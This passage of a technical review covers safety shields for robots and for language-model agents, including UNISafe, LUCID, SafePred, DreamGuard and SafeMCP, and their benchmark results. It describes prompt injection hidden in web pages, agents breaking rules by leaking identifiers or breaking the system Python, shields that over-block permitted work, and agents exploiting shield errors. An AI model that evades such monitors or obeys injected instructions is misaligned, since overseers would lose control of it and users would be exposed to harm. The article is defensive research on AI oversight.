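where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that all members expect. If two members predict the same curve, u is 0 however wide the curve is. If their curves have the same width and their centres are two standard deviations apart, u is 0.38, and at four standard deviations it is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two members. A filter that used the total spread of the predictions would also block actions whose outcome is random but well understood.

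The filter then replaces the failure margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the ensemble disagrees too much. Seo and colleagues compute the safety value from this margin, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer avoid an uncertain transition.

They measure the uncertainty of the transition because the predicted state alone can look familiar. In their example, the simulated car jumps out of a forbidden area and lands in an ordinary safe position, so only the jump itself is unusual.

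### What conformal coverage promises

UNISafe sets its threshold ε by conformal prediction, the method AnySafe uses to decide when two images show the same failure. Suppose engineers run a robot 19 times and record the model's largest prediction error in each run, and the 18th smallest of these errors is 14 cm. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 runs. The probability that this error is at most 14 cm is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%.

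This works for any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the new run and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But guaranteeing that failures are rare takes many runs. With 19 runs, the engineers can claim at most 95% coverage, by using the largest error. For 99% they need at least 99 runs, and for 99.99% at least 9,999.

Coverage is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 5% of runs cross an icy bridge, and the error always exceeds 14 cm on the bridge but stays below it in all other runs. Coverage is then 95%, above the guaranteed 90%, yet the margin is too small on every bridge crossing, where the robot needs it. If a task policy learns to cross the bridge more often, exchangeability also fails and coverage drops.

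UNISafe's guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, which is the less dangerous kind of error. Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar transitions because unfamiliar ones are, by definition, missing from the data. A familiar transition then falls below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee does not limit how often unfamiliar transitions also fall below the threshold and are wrongly passed.

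### When every member makes the same mistake

Cao and Bansal used their simulated car to test whether an ensemble detects errors in its world model. When the car entered the slippery zone, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. They also mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

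The likely reason is that every member was trained on the same recordings, in which the car moved at its normal speed. The situation looked similar to those recordings, and all the members predicted the same wrong distance. Adding more members trained on these recordings would not help.

A Gaussian process has the same weakness. The formula for its variance includes the training inputs but not the observed outcomes. If the training data covers a stretch of floor well, the error bars there are narrow, and they stay narrow when someone spills oil on it. They can widen only after the robot collects new data that contradicts the old.

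Another filter in the comparison, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when its learned safety values are inconsistent with each other. In the slippery zone, its warning score stayed at zero for several steps because the values came from rollouts in the wrong world model and were consistent with that model.

Tests on a real robot arm support this explanation. In one, the robot suddenly jerked a tomato out of a dustpan, a motion unlike those in the training data, and UNISafe prevented many of the failures. In another, the filter received outdated images. Each image was familiar, the ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe prevented far fewer failures. An ensemble can therefore detect an unfamiliar action or scene, but it may miss a familiar one that now has different consequences.

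UNISafe caused false passes for the car but false blocks for a simulated arm carrying a globe past a vase. After Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images in the arm task, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters. But its ensemble disagreed so often that the filter kept interrupting the task, and the arm frequently stalled. They suspect that contact between objects and a larger range of possible movements make disagreement more common in this task.

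### Long-run averages and the next action

Cao and Bansal's own filter noticed the slippery zone because it compares each prediction with the next observation. It adjusts its search radius by adaptive conformal inference, which updates a parameter α_t after each step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, and λ sets how fast α_t adapts. A miss lowers α_t, which raises the quantile of past errors that the filter uses as its radius.

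Before the filter caps the radius, this rule does not require exchangeability. The share of misses approaches α for any sequence of errors, even one that an opponent chooses. The guarantee can be this general because it constrains only the long-run share of misses, not when they occur. A filter that used an infinite radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth would meet a 20% target exactly, without using any information about the robot. It would have no safety margin if the dangerous action came on a fifth step.

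The cap on the radius weakens the bound further and brings back the exchangeability assumption. With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem limits the share of misses in an episode of T steps to

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95%. The first term is the target, the second comes from the cap, and the third allows time for adaptation. However long the episode, the limit never falls below 30%. On the real arm, where the researchers had 30 calibration runs, it never falls below 45% and holds with a probability of only 75%.

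A few misses may be enough to cause a crash, and misses are most likely just after the environment changes, because the radius still reflects earlier errors. But many misses are harmless. If the car is far from any obstacle, a prediction outside the radius doesn't change whether the action is safe. The theorem limits harmful and harmless misses together, so the evidence that the filter prevents failures comes from the experiments.

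When the model made only its natural errors, the filter had the fewest failures on the simulated arm and succeeded about as often as the other filters. On the real arm, it remained effective when the robot jerked the tomato and when the images were out of date. Each step took about 40 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as with the other filters but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

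### Training against the worst plausible outcome

Cao and Bansal's filter looks for the worst case at run time, and only one step ahead. Seo and Bajcsy build it into training. Their method, LUCID, adds an adversary, a network that changes the world model's predictions to make failure more likely, while the safety policy learns to prevent failure anyway. The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over f in F of E[V(z′)] },

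where F is the set of plausible predictions and f is the one the adversary picks. The ordinary latent safety value uses the average over the world model's own predictions instead, so a likely good outcome can hide an unlikely disaster.

Keeping the adversary realistic is difficult because a small change in a latent space with about 1,000 dimensions can produce a physically impossible state, such as a block falling through the object below it. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require that the changed prediction stay close to the original in KL divergence and that a second network identify the resulting state as similar to the training data.

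They calibrate both limits on held-out recordings, using the largest value in each recording, so coverage applies to whole runs. If α is 0.01 for each limit, the true transitions stay within both limits at every step in at least 98% of runs. This is a stronger guarantee than average coverage over steps, although the remaining 2% may still be the runs that matter most.

A simulated car shows how much the size of the set matters. The car travels at 1 m/s past a circular obstacle while disturbances push it by up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. Seo and Bajcsy could calculate from which states the worst disturbance would force a collision, and compare this with the filter's ratings:

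| Outcomes the filter considers | Safe states rated unsafe | Unsafe states rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction only | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Half the calibrated KL limit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated limits | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated KL limit | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated KL limit, no check for realistic states | 75.9% | 0.0% |

Doubling the KL limit removes most of the false passes but rules out nearly three quarters of the safe states. In test runs with the filter in control, the failure rate was 2.1% using the calibrated limits and 21.8% using the average prediction.

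A simpler approach is to draw ten predictions from the world model and use the worst. On the car, this left only 1.7% of unsafe states undetected, but it rated 16.2% of safe states as unsafe. It did worse on a more complex task, where a simulated robot arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's friction, weight and bounciness varied from run to run and the robot couldn't observe them, so many outcomes were possible and ten samples rarely included the worst. With a policy trained by reinforcement learning, 54% of runs failed without a filter, 50% with the worst of ten predictions, and 19% with LUCID.

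LUCID also raised the success rate on this task from 44% to 73%. Without the check for realistic states, no run succeeded and 43% still failed. Excessive caution can therefore leave the robot unsafe as well as unable to complete its task, perhaps because a safety policy that predicts failure for every action has little basis for choosing between them.

The drawback is clearer in a test that replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical conditions. LUCID reduced failures from 47% to 11%, while the success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%. Unfinished runs rose from 20% to 55%, so nearly all the prevented failures became unfinished runs. That is worthwhile if a failure breaks something, but not if the robot could simply try again. Replays are also a hard test of task performance, because a recording can't adapt after the filter has moved the robot.

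Seo and Bajcsy report that failures fell from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. They varied the friction by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape.

The adversary can use only outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. If no egg in the recordings ever stuck to the spatula, the adversary can't generate one that does. Training enforces the two limits only through penalties, so the adversary may exceed them. Nothing guarantees that it finds the worst outcome within them, either. The proof of coverage therefore doesn't establish a bound on failures.

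### A Bayesian bound on harm

All these methods depend on whether the set of plausible models contains the true one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what a shield could guarantee if the set does contain it. The shield starts with a list of theories and a prior weight for each. Each theory gives a probability for every observation and for harm after every action. The shield updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data comes in.

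The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose much. Let w₀ be its prior weight and w_t its weight after t observations. If the theory is true, the expected value of 1/w_t never increases from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such sequences, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

w_t ≥ δ · w₀ at every time t.

The shield can therefore ignore every theory whose weight is below δ · w₀. It then finds the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the proposed action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than this maximum, at any time and for any action. The data doesn't have to be independent, so the bound still holds when an agent chooses its actions in response to earlier results.

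Suppose the warehouse shield has two theories about the corridor. The "dry" theory has a prior weight of 90% and predicts no skids, while the "oily" theory has a prior weight of 10% and predicts a skid in 30% of crossings. If the shield averaged the two, it would estimate a 3% risk and allow a crossing under a 5% limit. The cautious rule uses the oily theory's 30% and blocks the crossing. With δ = 0.05, the shield keeps the oily theory until its weight falls below 0.05 · 10% = 0.5%, which takes nine crossings in a row without a skid. If the floor is oily, the chance of nine crossings without a skid is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, which is within the allowed 5%.

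But the shield blocks the crossings that would provide this evidence, so somebody else has to cross the corridor or the robot has to learn about the floor in another way. A latent shield that wrongly predicts danger has the same problem, because it never collects the data that would correct it.

The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list and the designer to know a minimum for its prior weight. If that minimum is one in a million and δ is 1%, the shield has to consider every theory with a weight of at least one in 100 million. For almost any action, at least one of so many theories is likely to predict harm, so the shield may block everything. If the true theory is missing, the bound gives no guarantee. This happened in the slippery zone, where every theory in the ensemble predicted that the car would move at its normal speed.

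One reply is that a theory on the list can substitute for the true one if it predicts the same observations and at least as much harm. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, since a shield for a delivery robot needn't model the weather on another continent. But the shield still needs a theory in which floors that have always been dry can become slippery.

The other practical obstacle is computation, since nobody can list and weigh every theory of a kitchen or a street. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes addressing this with Scientist AI, a system in which a neural network would learn to approximate the Bayesian probabilities. The system could then serve as a guardrail that rejects an agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The 2024 bound doesn't cover errors in the network's approximation, and an agent that searches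 for actions with a low estimated probability of harm can exploit these errors like any others in a shield's model.

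## Language models as simulators for computer-using agents

When an agent works on a website, in a file system or with online tools, the shield's world model can be a language model. The agent, usually a language model too, reads the screen or the tools' output and proposes a click, a command or a tool call. Developers in this field call the shield a guardrail.

In this setting, states and rules are text. A state may be an accessibility tree, the list of windows, buttons and fields that an operating system provides for screen readers. A rule may be a sentence such as "Do not release personal identifiers". A language model's training text covers enough about software for it to predict what many commands do, even without recordings from the computer in use. The model can also compare the predicted outcome with the rule, so nobody has to train a separate safety head.

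Language-model shields usually make one prediction per action, whereas AMBS runs 512 rollouts. Their risk score is a judgment rather than a measured frequency, so the error bounds for rollouts don't apply to it. Most of them also have no backup policy. They return a rejected action to the agent with an explanation, and the agent tries again, so safety depends partly on how the agent uses the prediction.

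### One report, checked twice

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, use the example of an agent that has to publish a report. The rules allow aggregate figures but forbid personal identifiers, and the draft still contains some. With invented risk scores, the check runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes to publish the draft. The shield intercepts the call, so nothing is public yet.
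2. The world model receives the task, the current state, the recent steps, the rules and the proposed call. It predicts that the identifiers will become public, names the rule this breaks, and gives a risk of 0.9.
3. The gate, a simple comparison, blocks the call because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.7.
4. The agent reads the explanation, removes the identifiers and proposes to publish the new version.
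5. The world model assesses this call from scratch, since any change to a tool or its inputs makes it a new candidate. The risk is now 0.1, and the report goes out.

The world model can assess only the text it receives. If the call refers to "draft 3" but the input doesn't include the draft, the world model can't detect the identifiers in it, just as the robot with the colour camera couldn't detect the temperature of the wax. Zhao and colleagues recorded one run in which the agent remarked that it had no tool for reading the draft it was working with. The agent's revision can also fail, for example by removing names but leaving birth dates and postcodes that identify the same people. Each further attempt gives the shield another chance to pass something unsafe.

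### SafePred

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield designed to prevent delayed harm. In the paper's example, an agent trying to get a Python project running changes the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The project now works, but the package manager and other services break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. Checking the command alone would probably not reveal the problem.

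SafePred prompts a general-purpose language model to predict each proposed action's short-term effect on the screen and its long-term effect on the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't undo. The model describes the long-term effect directly, without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when pages change and attackers can insert instructions at any point.

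The same model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break. A language model has extracted these rules from policy documents beforehand, and Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above the threshold, the agent receives an explanation with a suggested alternative and revises its plan for the rest of the task. In one test, the agent was about to type the placeholder "password" into an administrator prompt. SafePred predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and after the warning the agent waited for a person to enter the password.

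The main experiments used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method in most of these comparisons, also ran on Qwen3-Max and gave the agent feedback, but it judged actions without predicting their consequences.

| Shield | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
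| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's large gains on WASP are against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page. Chen and colleagues class all of these attacks as short-term risks. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carry the long-term risks that SafePred was designed for. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these tasks without a shield and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper lists a completion rate of 35% for the 44 tasks, but that repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of them with SafePred, one more than without a shield. These results are good evidence that SafePred stops agents from obeying hidden instructions, but very little evidence that it prevents delayed harm. A language model also judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

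On OS-Harm, SafePred increased the average number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and nearly tripled the average latency. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. With this model as its shield, the agent reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm but completed only 23% of the tasks, about as many as without a shield. The training predictions also came from OS-Harm, so these results don't show how the small model would handle unfamiliar tasks.

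### DreamGuard

DreamGuard uses a small language model with fixed weights only to convert the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A recurrent latent model uses these lists to update its state and predict the latent state after the action. One head estimates whether the action would cause harm directly, and another estimates whether the run is heading towards harm, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

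The researchers first train the latent model to predict the numbers for the next observation. They then train the heads on runs with a label for every step. For the second head, the target is 1 at the first harmful action and

exp(−(d − 1) / 1.5)

at an action d steps earlier, for d up to 3. The three preceding actions therefore get targets of 1, 0.51 and 0.26, and anything earlier gets 0.

At run time, DreamGuard averages the second head's scores over recent steps and combines them with the first head's score, so that strong evidence from either can trigger a stop. It stops the action if the combined score or the score for direct harm is above its threshold, but doesn't suggest an alternative. Conformal prediction on safe runs sets both thresholds. As with UNISafe, this limits false blocks but not false passes.

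The researchers trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift. On test runs from that benchmark, it intervened before the harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and stopped 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it intervened in 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, not always in time, and stopped between 10% and 29% of safe runs. Early warnings on SafetyDrift came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action, but the labels treat anything more than three steps before it as free of risk. Some of these warnings may therefore reflect the type of task more than a prediction of the harmful action.

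Predicting the next state seems to help. When the heads scored the current latent state instead of the predicted one, DreamGuard found about as many unsafe runs on the ASSE-Security benchmark (76% against 77%), but the share of safe runs it stopped rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

*DreamGuard* also tests its shield on a working agent, GPT-5.1, with simulated tools. The agent faced 48 dangerous tasks and 52 harmless ones. With the shield, the number of dangerous tasks that ended safely rose from 9 (19%) to 35 (73%), while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 47. TS-Guard, which judges each step without a world model, also left 47 harmless tasks completed, but 32 dangerous tasks ended safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard. DreamGuard is much faster than a shield that has to generate text. *DreamGuard* reports an average of 25 milliseconds per check, against 7 to 19 seconds for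 SafePred on the same benchmarks.

### Removing tools and training the forecast

A shield can also act before the agent proposes an action. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) puts the shield on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. Before the server carries out a call, the shield's model predicts the resulting state and identifies the tools that could cause irreversible harm in that state. The server then leaves those tools out of the next list it offers the agent. For example, an agent with administrator access might not be offered the tool that turns off the firewall, and would instead open only the port it needs. The server also blocks any call whose predicted result is already unsafe.

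With GPT-4o on the ToolEmu benchmark, SafeMCP raised the safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered the utility score from 0.25 to 0.22. SafeMCP's training data used tools from ToolEmu, so the test environment partly overlapped with the training data.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a short forecast of how a run will continue and then judge whether the run is safe, with the forecast as part of its input. Half of the reward for a forecast depends on its similarity to what happened next, and half on whether it led to correct judgments. Attacks succeeded in an average of 7.2% of runs across three benchmarks, compared with 12.3% without the forecast and 5.2% with a summary of the true future.

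The comparison with the true future is more informative than the one with no forecast, because a model trained to judge with a forecast may do badly without one, whatever the forecast would have contained. A summary of the true future helped, which suggests that the model uses the forecast's content. The forecast was much less useful early in a run. When the model saw only the first quarter of each run, attacks succeeded in 28% of runs.

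*SeerGuard* (2026) applies the idea to phone apps. It screens the user's instruction for malicious intent, then predicts the consequence of each action before the agent carries it out.

### Optional advice and compulsory checks

Most of these experiments compare complete systems. A higher safety score could come from accurate predictions, from the warnings that accompany them, or from the agent getting less done. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these by running the same agents in three settings:

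- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgment.
- **Advice.** The agent may ask a world model about a proposed action and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Blocking.** The shield checks every eligible action and returns those it rejects, as in the example of the report.

The experiments used four agent models, and by default the same model also served as the world model. The first of the two environments, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows that limit which tools, data and information flows an agent may use. Its safety score falls with each violation, and its completion score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the safety score, with completion in brackets.

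| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 (83.63) | 73.40 (84.42) | 85.10 (82.41) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 (88.07) | 70.12 (88.21) | 72.20 (88.16) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 (85.69) | 62.54 (84.22) | 74.50 (77.26) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 (89.81) | 75.12 (83.31) | 78.29 (85.15) |

Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents, while advice raised two scores and lowered two. Blocking also reduced completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT.

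In the second environment, IS-Bench, agents carry out simulated household tasks. With blocking, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose only for Gemini, from 20% to 33%. It fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and changed by less than two points for the other two models.

Some of these differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice, yet its share of safe successes was 27.5% without a world model and 22.0% with one available. Predictions can't have caused that drop, though the offer of advice might have. Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen without predictions three times on HarnessAudit, as a baseline for different world models, and it scored 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40 for safety. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking is therefore weak evidence on its own, while the gains of Qwen and GLM are harder to attribute to chance.

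The harm from advice also looks real for Qwen. With Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as predictors, advice lowered Qwen's safety score by 5.9 and 4.8 points respectively, while blocking raised it by 2.7 and 3.7.

On HarnessAudit, agents asked the world model for advice in 25% to 47% of runs, and in about nine out of ten cases their next proposal differed from the one they had asked about. But the recorded rate at which unsafe actions became safe ones was between 0% and 20%. Sometimes a wrong prediction reassured the agent. In one run, an agent preparing a compliance report asked for a check because the filing was irreversible. The world model predicted no violation, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

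A world model may also add little when it is the same model as the agent. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had no world model and still decided to switch off an electric fan before cleaning it.

Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on HarnessAudit (about 850,000 per task) and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Each check repeats the history and the rules, and each rejection requires a new proposal and another check.

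### Missed risks at later steps

Zhao and colleagues then tested prediction separately, using seven models on recorded runs. Given the run so far and a proposed action, each model predicted whether a particular step would break a rule and, if so, which rule. The step was either the proposed action or one of the next five (two in the household tasks).

Many models judged most steps correctly but missed many of the dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 100 steps break a rule, and a model flags two of those and nothing else. It is right 92% of the time, but its recall, the share of dangerous steps it finds, is only 20%. A shield using this predictor would wrongly pass the other eight. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly found high accuracy with low recall, especially in the household tasks when the model didn't have the task's specific rules.

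For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Recall recovered at later steps in some cases. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments for agents, kept its recall comparatively steady when it judged the later step directly. Simulating the steps in between was not reliably better than judging directly. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, simulation gave higher accuracy but lower recall at the sixth step.

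Part of this drop occurs because the model has to guess what the agent will do in the third step to predict whether that step will break a rule. This is different from the growth of prediction errors in a physical simulation. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a summary and then publish it with the identifiers still in it. A world model might correctly predict that the identifiers will leak but expect the leak one step too early. The test would count this as a false alarm at one step and a missed risk at the next, although a shield could have used the warning. The results therefore show that these models can't reliably predict when a violation will happen. They provide less evidence about whether a model can detect that a run is going wrong, which SafePred's long-term prediction and DreamGuard's second head attempt to do.

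### Changing the prediction

A correct prediction helps only if it changes what happens next. In the blocking setting, it can do this through the risk judgment, which the gate uses, or the explanation, which the agent reads. Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions on HarnessAudit to see which parts mattered.

In one test they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another they inverted the whole prediction, which reversed each of the gate's decisions to block or pass an action. They also replaced the prediction with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where the shield carries out the proposed action and checks the result. The table again shows safety, with completion in brackets.

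| Source of the feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 (83.6) | 64.4 (85.7) | 69.5 (88.1) |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 (82.4) | 74.5 (77.3) | 72.2 (88.2) |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 (13.7) | 87.4 (19.8) | 100.0 (4.7) |
| Sandbox | 84.7 (78.3) | 73.8 (78.6) | 82.4 (89.7) |

The inverted predictions produced the highest safety scores for all three agents. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that uses inverted predictions blocks most of them. The agent then gets almost nothing done and has few opportunities to break a rule. The gate would let dangerous actions through, but the agent probably rarely gets far enough to propose them.

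With irrelevant explanations, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion fell to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues had left the risk judgment in place, so the gate still blocked actions based on the original prediction. The result therefore doesn't support their claim that safety gains are independent of the predictions' content. It does show that relevant explanations helped Qwen finish its tasks, presumably by pointing it to an action that would pass. Testing the judgment itself would require blocking the same share of actions at random, which none of their tests does.

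GLM behaved much like Qwen, but Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when its explanations were missing, garbled or irrelevant. With the sandbox, Gemini's safety score was ten points higher than with normal predictions and its completion score was slightly higher, so it apparently could use accurate information.

For Qwen and GLM, the sandbox was no better than the predictions, and all three agents still committed violations. An exact check of one action covers only that action's effects and the rules being tested. For example, an agent may be allowed to copy confidential figures into a working file, but then commit a violation later by sending the file to somebody. The shield that looked two seconds ahead in the water tank failed in a similar way, even though its model was perfect.

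A shield can also correctly block an action, then allow it when the agent proposes it again. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The shield blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model's output mentioned the live strip but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because the task required pouring. The agent poured the water, and the run failed its safety check.

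### What the safety scores leave out

An agent that does nothing scores well on safety, so a safety score is hard to interpret without a completion score. The share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a rule is more informative.

SafePred also does well by this measure. The share of tasks that the agent completed while following the rules rose from 51% to 96% on WASP and from 22% to 34% on OS-Harm, which an agent couldn't have achieved merely by becoming less active. In DreamGuard's live test, the agent still completed nearly all the harmless tasks it had completed before, which is also reassuring. However, the test doesn't show whether the agent could have finished the legitimate part of a dangerous task, and DreamGuard ends such a run without helping the agent finish that part.

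Several differences could explain why Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains. The hidden instructions in WASP are already in the page when the agent reads them, so a shield can catch them without predicting far ahead. GPT-4o often obeyed them, which left a lot of room for improvement. SafePred also used a different model for its world model than for the agent, and a second model's judgment may help more than consulting the agent's own model again. The outside model can't be the whole explanation, because HarmonyGuard used the same one and did less well.

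SafePred did much worse when other researchers tested it. In the live test with GPT-5.1, it raised the number of dangerous tasks that ended safely from 9 to 20 out of 48, but lowered the number of harmless tasks completed from 49 to 35 out of 52. These researchers were developing a competing shield, and their test used tool calls, whereas SafePred was built for agents that operate a screen. Even so, the gap between this result and the 97.6% on WASP is large. Zhao and colleagues, whose blocking setting uses SafePred's prediction method, measured gains of 3 to 10 points on HarnessAudit.
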